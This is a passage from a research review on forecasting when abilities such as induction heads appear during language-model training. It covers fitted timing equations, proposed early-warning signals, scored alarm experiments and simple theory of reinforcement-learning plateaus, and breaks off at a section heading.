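All these calculations use the exact average gradient. A real run estimates the gradient from a batch of text, and the estimate is noisy, so batch size may affect when a jump happens in a way these theories cannot describe.

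Developers also rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. They mostly use Adam or a relative of it, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Gradients are tiny on a plateau, so this division makes the steps much larger, and the network may leave the plateau sooner and follow a different law of growth. Gibson and colleagues found that their scaling held in a standard architecture trained with plain gradient descent and simple position weights. Their theory did not capture the effects of the more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings that large language models use.

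Natural text is harder still, because a model learns many skills from it at once and the circuits for those skills compete. Gibson and colleagues studied a small case of this competition. Their network formed an induction head only if the training data came from more than about 94 different chains. With fewer, it memorised the chains instead. Above the threshold, adding more chains didn't change when the induction head formed.

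They showed that this threshold results from a race between the induction circuit and a memorising one. Slowing the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was seeing, which makes memorising faster, raised it about tenfold. The circuit that predicts slightly better early in training gains influence over the output, and the other then receives a weaker gradient and falls further behind. Close to the threshold, the outcome depends on the random seed. Each of 64 runs on data from 94 chains either formed the head early or had still not formed it after 50,000 steps.

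An induction head that forms first may not last. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the network forms an induction head, then gradually loses it and memorises the chains instead. A developer who correctly predicted when this ability would appear could still be wrong about whether the finished model has it.

These omissions affect some of the theory's predictions more than others. Predicting that a model will learn a simple rule before a more complex one requires no measured constants. A scaling law requires few, because it only describes how the wait before a jump changes with another quantity. Predicting when the jump will happen requires all of them, including the starting weights, the learning rate and the equivalents of I and F for the training text. Nobody knows how to measure those last two for text from the internet.

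### An equation for induction heads

Researchers can also fit an equation to finished runs without using a theory. In *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of natural text, varying the number of sequences per batch and tokens per sequence. They added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for a total of 35.

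At each checkpoint they gave the model a random string of tokens twice in a row. They measured how much attention each head paid, during the second pass, to the token that had followed the current one in the first pass. The score stays near zero, then climbs. They took the bend where the climb starts as the moment of formation, and found that

steps ≈ 575,000 × B^(−0.37) × C^(−0.62)

where B is the number of sequences per batch and C the number of tokens per sequence. Adding model size to the equation made no difference.

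The fitted and actual values have a correlation of about 0.98. Predicting models left out of the fit is a harder test. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to 28 models and applied it to the other seven, in five different splits, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. They also trained six of the configurations with three seeds each. These are the averages, next to what the equation gives:

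| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Actual step | Step from the equation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 16,000 | −21% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,800 | +1% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,900 | −10% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,900 | −34% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,350 | +39% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 0% |

Changing the seed moved the date by only about 2% to 16% (one standard deviation), so most of the larger errors in the table come from the equation and not from chance. This small spread fits the gentle slope that Gibson and colleagues describe much better than a saddle point that a network leaves only when its starting weights are lucky. Both conclusions rest on only three seeds, however.

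This equation is the closest anyone has come to predicting the timing of a capability jump before a run starts, and it works fairly well for induction heads. It isn't a warning system, however, because it predicts that induction heads in the Pythia models form at about step 410 of 143,000, or 0.3% of the way through the run.

 Developers would want notice of abilities that appear much later, and no comparable equation exists for those.

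The equation might also fail for a frontier run. Going from 16 to 128 sequences per batch cut the wait from 3,200 steps to 970, but going on to 512 only cut it to 810. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that larger batches stop helping once the gradient estimate is accurate enough. The equation is a power law, which can't level off like this, so it may be wrong for the very large batches used in frontier runs. Aoyama and colleagues also trained all their models with the same learning rate, so the equation can't show how changing it would affect the timing. The six Pythia models are good evidence that model size doesn't matter, but they share one batch size and one sequence length, so they add only one new configuration.

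The equation and the theory seem to disagree about sequence length. Gibson and colleagues' theory predicts that going from 256 to 1,024 tokens makes induction heads form about 2.6 times later, while the equation predicts that they form about 2.3 times earlier. Aoyama and colleagues explain that longer sequences make it harder to find the right earlier token, but also put more tokens into each training step and contain more repeated pairs. The theory captures the harder search, but the other effects are stronger in natural text. When training is measured in tokens instead of steps, the equation also predicts that the heads form later, by a factor of 1.7. A developer who applied the theory's scaling law to training steps would still move the forecast in the wrong direction.

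The content of the text also matters, but for whether heads form rather than when. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token recurs within a sequence and how reliably the same token follows it each time. Heads failed to form when either was too low. They needed a reliability of about 20% when half of all tokens were recurrences, and about 37% when only a tenth were. Changing only the share of passages with repeated pairs affected how strong the heads became, but not when they formed. Gibson and colleagues likewise found with their chains that the variety of the data determined whether the head formed, but not when.

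### Ten runs of the same model

The timing of induction heads may be unusually predictable. Baherwani and colleagues looked at other skills in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The tasks included finishing a sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt, completing a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and ending a sentence with the right one of two names. They dated each skill to the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's top prediction. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the dates are accurate to within about 500 steps.

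Runs of the same size learned to finish the repeated sequence at points scattered throughout training, and some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, and larger models learned earlier on average. Choosing the right name was harder, and most runs with somewhat more than 100 million parameters did not learn to do it.

This result and the finding that model size has no effect on induction heads probably concern different things, so they need not conflict. Even small models learned early on to complete a previously seen word, the task closest to plain induction. The other tasks need several heads to learn complementary patterns. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for useful patterns separately, so a model with more heads has more chances to find them. In their experiments on artificial data, adding heads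 consistently helped. If the data push every model steadily toward a pattern, as they seem to with induction, extra heads may make little difference.

Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns from the checkpoint after a jump into the one before it. They tried each head separately, then combined the 16 most helpful patterns, which recovered most of the gain. The earlier model could therefore already use the information but did not attend to the right positions.

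A developer couldn't use this as a forecast, because the patterns come from a later checkpoint that wouldn't exist yet when the forecast was made. The experiment also went back only one checkpoint. Testing the same patterns on earlier checkpoints would help show how long a model can be one step away from a skill.

Each of these dates is for a single prompt, and different prompts for the same task can jump at different times in the same model. Baherwani and colleagues compared the most important heads for different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models. The overlap was nearly five times what would be expected by chance, but far from complete. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that a model learns how to copy at one moment and learns when to copy more gradually. If so, the score on a benchmark with hundreds of prompts would rise less abruptly than the score on any one prompt.

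### Late, or never?

Ten seeds are enough to show that chance matters, but too few to measure how much. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition, with 200 seeds at each model size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one of runs that had learned a general method and one of runs that had not. As models grew, the most common score jumped, but the share of successful runs rose gradually.

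Researchers found similar clusters in language models. They took a 500-million-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because the models couldn't handle the question format. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all runs scored about 25% or higher. These models were relearning a skill after damage, which may differ from learning it for the first time.

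The clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the questions, so the all-or-nothing score hadn't created them. The ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer couldn't have used it to tell successful runs from failures.

All these results describe finished runs, where a failure could mean that the run was late or that it would never have succeeded. If every run eventually jumps, the success rate is the share of runs that jump before training stops, and more training would raise it. If circuits compete, as in the Markov chains, a failed run may have settled on a different solution. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler wrong one. Most of the six-layer models applied the correct rule to every new sentence, but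 some consistently applied the wrong one, so they weren't just late.

### A date, a distribution or an order?

On its own, the theory predicts some scaling laws and the order in which a model learns skills. Even that order is reliable only if some skills are clearly easier than others. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, which had 16 patterns of about equal difficulty, networks trained with different random seeds learned the patterns in different orders.

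After fitting dozens of finished runs, researchers can predict when induction heads will form, usually to within about 40%. For skills that depend more on chance, a developer could at best estimate a distribution of times, and would need repeated small runs to do so because the solvable models don't supply the constants.

Such a distribution would still be useful. Suppose that, of ten small runs, five jump in the first half of training, two jump in the second half and three never jump. At the start of a new run, the estimated chance of a jump is 70%. If there has been no jump by halfway, it falls to 40%, because only two of the five small runs that had not jumped by then did so later. These estimates are rough, because seven jumps in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

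A developer would also have to adjust the distribution for a much larger model, which will probably jump earlier. The small models must also be large enough to learn the skill. In the addition experiments, no model with fewer than three layers learned the general method with any seed, so repeated runs at that size would have suggested that the skill was impossible to learn. And the distribution only describes how runs of this kind tend to behave, while a developer needs to know how close the current run is to a jump.

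## Which signals move before a jump, and has any forecast been scored?

To tell how close a run is to a jump, a developer needs a signal that moves before the jump. Researchers have proposed many, but most of the evidence for them comes from finished runs in which the signal moved first, and doesn't include a count of false alarms. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) fixed a forecasting rule in advance, scored it on new runs and counted the false alarms.

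### Signals built on a known mechanism

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) strongly influenced the search for such signals. Barak and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity, the odd-or-even task that Michaud and colleagues later used. The error stays near 50% for most of training and then drops to zero. They showed that the average gradient can be slightly larger for the relevant positions from the first step, and that training then amplifies the difference. The timing of the drop is also evidence against a random search, which would sometimes succeed early. In a million runs, they saw none that finished in much less than the typical time.

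To follow this hidden progress, they tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This change grows while the error is flat, and it looks different in a network trained on noise, where there is nothing to learn. They also proved that an idealised network that multiplies three or more sums together spends almost the whole wait with an error of at least 49%. Each relevant weight in that network grows in proportion to the product of the others, as in the network with three weights in a row. The length of the wait depended mostly on the starting weights, and runs with the same starting weights finished at similar times even when trained on different examples.

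Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, derived their signals by working out how a trained network computes its answers. Their one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. It quickly memorised its training examples but got almost every new example wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly generalised. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The trained network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating, using five frequencies.

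This gave Nanda and colleagues two things to measure at earlier checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they deleted everything from the output except the five frequencies and measured the error. For the excluded loss, they deleted only those frequencies and measured the error on the training examples, which shows how much the network still relies on memorisation. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat while the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The circuit was therefore forming for thousands of passes before the test loss dropped, which happened as weight decay, a pressure that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. But Nanda and colleagues could not tell in advance what value either measure would have at the jump, and they said they could not predict when it would happen.

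Attention can also show progress before the loss does. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025), a one-layer transformer learns to add neighbouring numbers in a list. The share of attention that goes to the numbers needed for each sum rises from near zero to about 0.8 over training. Much of the early rise comes between steps 50 and 150, when the loss is barely falling.

Gopalani and Hu also showed that attention helps to cause the jump. They shortened the plateau by multiplying the attention on the right positions by ten from the start, and lengthened it by multiplying that attention by 0.5 or 0.2. A network that started with its final attention weights had no significant plateau, but one that started with the final weights of its other layers still had a plateau.

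Measuring restricted loss, excluded loss or the attention share requires knowing what the finished circuit looks like. Nanda and colleagues identified their five frequencies in a network that had already generalised. A developer could therefore use these signals only for a capability that an earlier model had acquired and researchers had explained. Induction meets this condition, which makes it a good test case, but few other abilities do.

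### Signals that need no mechanism

Other signals require no knowledge of the circuit, and the simplest comes from the training loss. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps of each loss curve and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations. Across the combinations, strong early oscillations correlated with high accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps.

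This forecasts whether a network will generalise, but not when. A developer may also learn little from it, because the runs differed in settings that the developer chose. High learning rates, for example, make the loss oscillate more but do not necessarily lead to generalisation.

Gopalani and Hu describe two signs that a model is on a plateau. It outputs the same token several times in a row, and its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each position, become nearly parallel. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of the output tokens in their small model matched the next one, and the average cosine similarity of the hidden states reached about 0.95, where 1 means exactly parallel. Both measures started to fall shortly before the loss dropped. They found the same signs early in the pretraining of Pythia and of AI2's open OLMo models. A large model learns thousands of things after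 that stage, so a developer can't use these signs to predict which ability is coming.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, makes the strongest claim for a signal of this type. It uses a measure called RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the hidden states really occupy. If pᵢ is the share of the i-th singular value in their total, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

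which gives 1 when all the states lie along one line and 10 when they spread evenly over ten directions. Billa trained transformers of six sizes on eight tasks such as sorting and multiplication, and computed RankMe separately for each task. It fell sharply, recovered, and only then did accuracy on the hard tasks rise. This order held for every hard task at every size.

RankMe's perfect record is limited evidence that it can predict jumps, because an alarm set to go off at step 1,000 of every run would have done as well. RankMe fell within the first 1,000 steps in all cases, and the hard tasks are by definition those that a model takes thousands of steps to learn. It also did not predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first.

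The Pythia results also include something close to a false alarm. On a set of logical deduction problems, RankMe in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was lowest at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. The model still scored zero at step 10,000, then reached 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end. RankMe fell and recovered on the same schedule in the 410-million-parameter model, but that model never scored above 28% and later fell to 4%.

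Billa also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the next correct token from the hidden states, and they often succeeded when the model failed. In the smallest model, shortly before it learned multiplication, the probe got 76% of tokens right while the model got 44% of answers right. Part of this difference arises because the model was scored on whole answers and the probe on single tokens. On number comparison, probes did well even on a model with random weights.

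The local learning coefficient measures how freely a model's weights can move without raising the loss. Suppose a network has two weights and we allow the loss to rise by at most a small amount ε. If moving either weight raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance, the allowed settings fill a disc with an area proportional to ε. If one weight has no effect on the loss, they fill a strip with an area proportional to ε^½. The coefficient is the exponent of ε, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, so a lower value means more freedom.

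Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient by changing a checkpoint's weights in small noisy steps, with a penalty for moving far from their starting values. The less the loss rose on average, the lower the coefficient. They repeated this throughout the training of a two-layer language model with three million parameters and divided training into stages at the points where the resulting curve was flat. Most stages matched something the model was learning. It first learned which token tends to follow which, then common short phrases, and then formed previous-token heads, followed by induction heads.

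The stages coincide with these changes rather than precede them. A flat point is also easiest to recognise after the curve has started to rise or fall again. Billa likewise found no distinct event in this coefficient before a capability appeared. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to show up in it. They also saw the coefficient fall while previous-token heads were forming, which suggests that the model was becoming simpler. Theories of saddle-to-saddle learning predict growing complexity, so they don't account for this fall.

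Hoogland and colleagues' most useful finding for forecasting was that the heads that later formed the induction circuit started reading from and writing to the same part of the model's internal state before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed. However, the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished model.

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, measure how much the losses on different examples fluctuate together. They record the loss on each of a fixed set of examples over a window of recent steps, compute the covariance matrix of these losses, and take the variance of its eigenvalues. If the losses fluctuate independently, the eigenvalues are similar and their variance is low. If the network starts to change in a way that affects many examples at once, one eigenvalue grows much larger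 than the rest and the variance rises. In their experiments, which included grokking and the formation of induction heads, the variance rose before the transition. But as Howe points out, they gave no lead times or false-alarm rates and did not compare it with simpler signals. This method can also miss an ability that none of the chosen examples requires.

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) offers another early warning that needs no labels, a ratio computed from the hidden states that indicates when they start to separate into distinct groups. Its clearest result comes from networks that split a model's activity into separate features: those among the purest tenth after 5% of training ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the least pure tenth. Early purity therefore helps predict which features researchers will be able to interpret, but not when a new ability will appear.

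| Signal | What a developer must know beforehand | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight change (Barak and colleagues) | That the network is learning only one task | Throughout the plateau |
| Restricted and excluded loss (Nanda and colleagues) | The finished circuit | Before the jump |
| Attention on the right positions (Gopalani and Hu) | The right positions | Before the jump |
| Repetition and parallel hidden states (Gopalani and Hu) | Nothing | Up at the start of the plateau, down shortly before its end |
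| Early loss oscillations (Notsawo and colleagues) | Nothing | In the first 400 steps, with no date for the jump |
| RankMe (Billa) | Examples of the task | Early in training, whether or not the model later succeeds |
| Local learning coefficient (Hoogland and colleagues) | Nothing | During the change |
| Variance of eigenvalues (Hennick and Corlouer) | Examples that require the ability | Before the jump, by an unstated margin |

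### Thirty forecasts of the same jump

Howe tested whether the previous-token head can be used to forecast the induction circuit that depends on it. The main experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers, with the same settings but different seeds, on an artificial language in which a fixed table gives the probability of each token following another. Stretches of text also repeat at varying distances, so a model can't predict the repeats by copying from a fixed distance back and needs an induction circuit.

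The alarm goes off when the previous-token score of a first-layer head, roughly the share of its attention on the token just before, reaches 0.10. The jump counts once copying gives the model an advantage of at least 2 nats (making the correct token about seven times as likely) in two consecutive tests.

The jumps came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Runs with earlier alarms also jumped earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm always came at least 825 steps before the jump. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time from the start of training to the jump.

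For comparison, Howe looked for the best possible alarm based on the training loss, choosing its threshold with hindsight. This alarm ranked the runs with the same correlation, 0.977, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in at least one run it came after the jump. An alarm that detects each jump as it happens will put the runs in the right order, so a high correlation doesn't show that a signal can forecast. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone and reported that this had been a mistake.

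To give the forecast a range, Howe used the first 15 runs to measure how far the actual jumps were from a forecast of 975 steps after the alarm, and chose a range that should contain 90% of them. The range was 300 steps wide and contained the jump in all 15 of the other runs. A forecast based only on the usual timing, without the alarm, would have needed a range of 1,750 steps to cover all 30 runs, so the alarm made the forecast about six times as precise.

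### Runs that could not learn to copy

To count false alarms, Howe trained 15 models in which induction never appears. Ten were trained on the same language with all repetition removed, so they had no reason to learn to copy. The other five had only one layer, which is too few for the circuit. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form even without repetition and cause false alarms, but in this language the preceding token is useful only for copying.

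Howe then froze the rule, published it and applied it to new kinds of run. With a wider model and less repetition in the text, all ten jumps fell within the forecast range. With a new table of probabilities, which amounts to a new language, nine of ten did. Each test also included three runs that could not learn to copy, and none set off the alarm. For induction in these small models, the rule meets all four conditions for a useful warning.

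Next, Howe tried to make the rule fail by designing a language in which the preceding token is useful even without induction, because it affects which token comes next. Previous-token heads should then form whether or not the model can learn induction, and they did. The simple alarm went off in all ten runs that could not learn to copy, between steps 650 and 4,400.

A stricter alarm, which required both the previous-token head and an early, partial rise in copying performance in the same test, produced no false alarms in either language. Neither signal was reliable alone, since the rise in copying also misfired in two of ten runs. In ten runs of the new language that learned induction, the combined alarm ranked the jumps perfectly and came a median of 1,900 steps before them. The previous-token head forms early in this language for reasons unrelated to copying, so the rise in copying probably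 determined most of the alarm's timing. That is a little surprising, because in the original 30 runs the early rise had almost no correlation with when the jump occurred (−0.03).

The failure matters more than the repair. A circuit that is necessary for a dangerous ability can also be useful for many harmless ones, and its appearance would then be weak evidence of the dangerous ability. Howe found the problem only by building a language to expose it, and a developer can't be sure of having thought of every such case.

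### Why the fixed gap became a ratio

The frozen rule predicted that the jump would come about 975 steps after the alarm. It failed when Howe tested it with different training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The earlier tests had succeeded because their changes happened to leave the overall pace of learning about the same.

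Across 80 runs from all the experiments, Howe found that the alarm came at a nearly constant fraction of the time to the jump, with a median of 0.843 and a range of 0.739 to 0.898. The jump therefore came at about 1.19 times the alarm time, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36. Because Howe had found this pattern after the fact, Howe kept the range fixed and tested it on five new models, trained at a learning rate not used before. All five jumped within the range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm time, and there were no false alarms.

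The two-weight network shows why both rules could work. With σ = τ = 1 and s₀ = 0.000001, as before, an alarm set at s = 0.01 goes off at t = 4.6, and s reaches 0.5 at t = 6.9. Halving the learning rate doubles both times, to 9.2 and 13.8, so the gap between them doubles but their ratio is still 1.5. Making the starting value ten times smaller delays both times by 1.15, so the gap is still 2.3 but the ratio falls to 1.4. A fixed gap therefore suits runs that differ only in their starting weights, and a fixed ratio suits runs that differ in learning rate.

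The theory fits real training only roughly. It predicts that halving the learning rate will exactly double the gap, and it leaves out batch size. It also doesn't explain why the fraction is 0.84. Howe hypothesizes that induction competes with other things the model could learn for influence over the weights.

The ratio rule works under more conditions than the fixed gap, but it is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed gap puts the jump between steps 6,325 and 6,625. The ratio rule puts it between steps 6,105 and 7,480, a range nearly as wide as the spread of the original 30 runs. The ratio rule is most useful for a new configuration, where nobody knows the usual timing. If it held for a frontier run and the alarm went off on day 30, the jump would come between day 33 and day 41.

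### Failures on grokking

Before turning to language, Howe had tried similar methods on 466 grokking runs, including transformers doing modular arithmetic and networks classifying handwritten digits. On the digits, under familiar conditions, a forecaster that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay between memorising and generalising. It raised no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure.

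The forecaster failed when Howe changed how the networks trained. One of its inputs was the overall size of the weights, which normally shows how close a network is to generalising. When some of Howe's interventions held this size fixed, the median warning time fell to zero. The change made the inputs that had prevented false alarms useless. A simpler probe of the hidden states still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms. Combining the probe with a limit on weight size, which was taken from earlier work on the mechanism and not fitted to the data, gave 12,400 steps of warning under the changed conditions. Thresholds fitted on either arithmetic or digits did not work on the other.

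On modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5% or less. Some networks built the right internal structure but never generalised, and these showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jumps. Modular arithmetic is a more demanding test than the language experiments, where the runs without induction lacked either the data or the layers to learn it.

A spectral probe that needs no knowledge of the mechanism seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice, by far the longest lead in the project. But it raised false alarms on new runs, and Howe found that it had mostly been detecting which runs had received an intervention. Hennick and Corlouer's indicator uses a different calculation and may do better, but nobody has yet tested it this way.

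### How far the result reaches

Howe's positive result concerns one capability in two-layer models trained on synthetic languages. Howe alone designed the runs, rules and tests, used one consumer graphics card, and recorded the predictions in a personal repository rather than an outside registry. Across all experiments, the properly combined alarm did not go off in any of the 33 runs that could not learn induction, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

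That rate also applies only to runs in which learning was impossible. Developers face uncertainty when a model could acquire an ability but may not. Gibson and colleagues' runs near the threshold, where the random seed determines whether an induction head forms, would be a harder test.

The timing in Howe's runs also varied little, with the slowest taking 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Timing varied more in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), where the length of the plateau on a synthetic task had a standard deviation of 22% to 71% of its average when only the seed changed. The paper attributes this to the randomness of escaping a saddle point. An alarm would be more useful on a task with this much variation, but Howe's results don't show whether it would work there.

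### The order of events in public models

Howe also examined public checkpoints of models trained on ordinary text. In five Pythia models, the previous-token score had reached about 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, while the induction score was still 0.02. By the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score had jumped to 0.93.

The previous-token head also appeared before copying in both generations of OLMo, which use different architectures and data. At 8 billion tokens, the first generation had a clear previous-token head but a copying advantage of only 0.71 nats. The advantage passed the 2-nat mark by 12 billion. At 1 billion tokens, the second generation had the head but could not copy. It could copy by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion.

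This is good evidence that the previous-token head also comes first outside artificial languages. The checkpoints are too far apart to tell us much about lead time, and there is no evidence about false alarms because all of these models learned induction. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters later partly lost it, with its induction score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

All five Pythia models acquired induction at the same checkpoint, while Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia runs with different seeds learned particular copying tasks at widely scattered times. These findings are compatible, partly because the checkpoints were far apart. Pythia processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, so Howe's two checkpoints are steps 512 and 1,000. "The same token count" therefore means only that all five jumps fell between those steps, and one could have come nearly twice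 as late as another without the difference being detected.

The true variation is probably also small, because the models share the batch size and sequence length that largely determine the timing in Aoyama and colleagues' equation. Baherwani and colleagues' harder tasks require more than plain induction, so a model can have working induction heads by step 1,000 and still be unable to continue a given sequence until much later.

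*PolyPythias* (2025) added public runs with other seeds, like those that Baherwani and colleagues studied. Howe later argued that public models can't show whether an alarm predicts the timing of an individual run, because each configuration has only one run. Checkpoints in the *PolyPythias* runs are too far apart to show when plain induction appears, but the step at which models learn many of the later tasks differs by tens of thousands between seeds. Researchers could choose a candidate precursor for one of those tasks, fix an alarm using half of the seeds and score it on the rest. Some of the smaller models never learned the repeated-sequence task, so researchers could also use their runs to count false alarms.

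## Can theory foresee jumps during reinforcement learning?

The solvable models described so far learn from a fixed supply of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which changes the theory. During pretraining, the model sees the correct next token even if it gave that token almost no probability, but during reinforcement learning it sees a correct solution only if it produces one. If it solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, the other 9,999 give it almost no information about how to succeed.

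Recent progress seems to depend heavily on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering brought a one-off jump on three of four measures of capability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Heavier use of reinforcement learning roughly coincided with other changes, so it may not explain all of the improvement. But the three measures that improved faster mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

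### A model with two choices

Suppose that a model can give only two responses to a problem, a right one that earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one that earns 0. A single number θ sets the probability of the right response through softmax:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The average reward is simply p. Policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning for language models, moves θ in the direction that raises the average reward, at a rate equal to the slope of p, which is p(1 − p). Each small change in θ then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the same factor enters twice:

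dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Integrating from the starting probability p₀ to one half gives the wait:

T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

The first term dominates when p₀ is small, so a task that the model initially solves a tenth as often takes about ten times as long to learn. If a teacher showed the model the right response every time, as in pretraining, the equation would be dp/dt = p(1 − p)², and the learning time would depend only on the logarithm of p₀, as in the two-weight network.

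| Starting success rate | Wait if shown the right response | Wait with policy gradient | Rise from 10% to 90%, as a share of the policy-gradient wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | 10.2 | 10,017 | 0.3% |

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) traced plateaus in reinforcement learning to the extra factor of p, which appears because the model generates its own training data. When they replaced policy gradient with supervised learning in the same small problem, the saddle points and plateaus disappeared.

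### Success at the start as a forecast

In the two-choice model, a developer can forecast the jump by measuring the success rate p before training. The rate hardly changes for most of the time before the jump. Starting from 0.1%, it reaches only 0.2% at t = 500 and is still below 1% at t = 900, although the jump comes at t = 1,013. But 1/p falls by almost exactly 1 per unit of time, so a developer can plot it and extend the straight line to estimate when the jump will come.

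Measuring such small rates takes many attempts. If a model succeeds in 10 of 10,000 attempts, its true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%, which puts the jump between about t = 550 and t = 2,100. If it never succeeds, the developer learns only that the wait will be long. The developer must also convert the theory's units of time into training steps, which requires an earlier run or some visible progress in the current one.

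Researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a pass@128 of 12%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to pretraining checkpoints and found that those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes using pass@k at large k to choose which model to train further, without running reinforcement learning on every candidate. Both papers use pass@k to predict how much a model will gain, but not when in training the gain will occur.

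*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. A model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has a pass@32 of 99.99%.

A more direct test is to run a short stretch of reinforcement learning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) ran 500 steps from successive checkpoints of the open OLMo-2 models. Early checkpoints gained little, while later ones improved when the rewards were correct. Later still, even random rewards produced large gains, probably by bringing out abilities the model already had. Results varied considerably between seeds, so a developer would need several short runs per checkpoint.

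### The law changes with the algorithm

Developers often use a variant of policy gradient called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model makes a group of attempts at each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. A similar method, RLOO, leaves out the division.

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived equations for both. They assumed that training adjusts the probabilities directly instead of through a network's weights. Up to a constant, RLOO then gives dp/dt = p(1 − p), and GRPO gives dp/dt = √(p(1 − p)). They also considered the cost of finding successes, by assuming that each unit of progress takes about 1/p attempts. Solving their equations shows how much longer the wait becomes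 if the starting success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%:

| Method | How much longer the wait becomes |
|---|---|
| Two-choice policy gradient | 9.4 times |
| RLOO, counted in updates | 1.5 times |
| GRPO, counted in updates | 1.1 times |
| RLOO, counted in attempts | 9.8 times |
| GRPO, counted in attempts | 3.4 times |

A developer who used the wrong row could misestimate the wait by a large factor. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) introduces a modified policy gradient for which the bound on the time needed to escape a bad start is only logarithmic. A better training algorithm could therefore make a jump happen earlier than a developer would forecast from older runs.

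The equations also assume unlimited attempts at each problem. With groups of 16 attempts and a success rate of 0.1%, about 98% of groups contain no success. Under GRPO or RLOO, these groups do not update the model, because every attempt scores the same as the average.

### Competing responses and competing tasks

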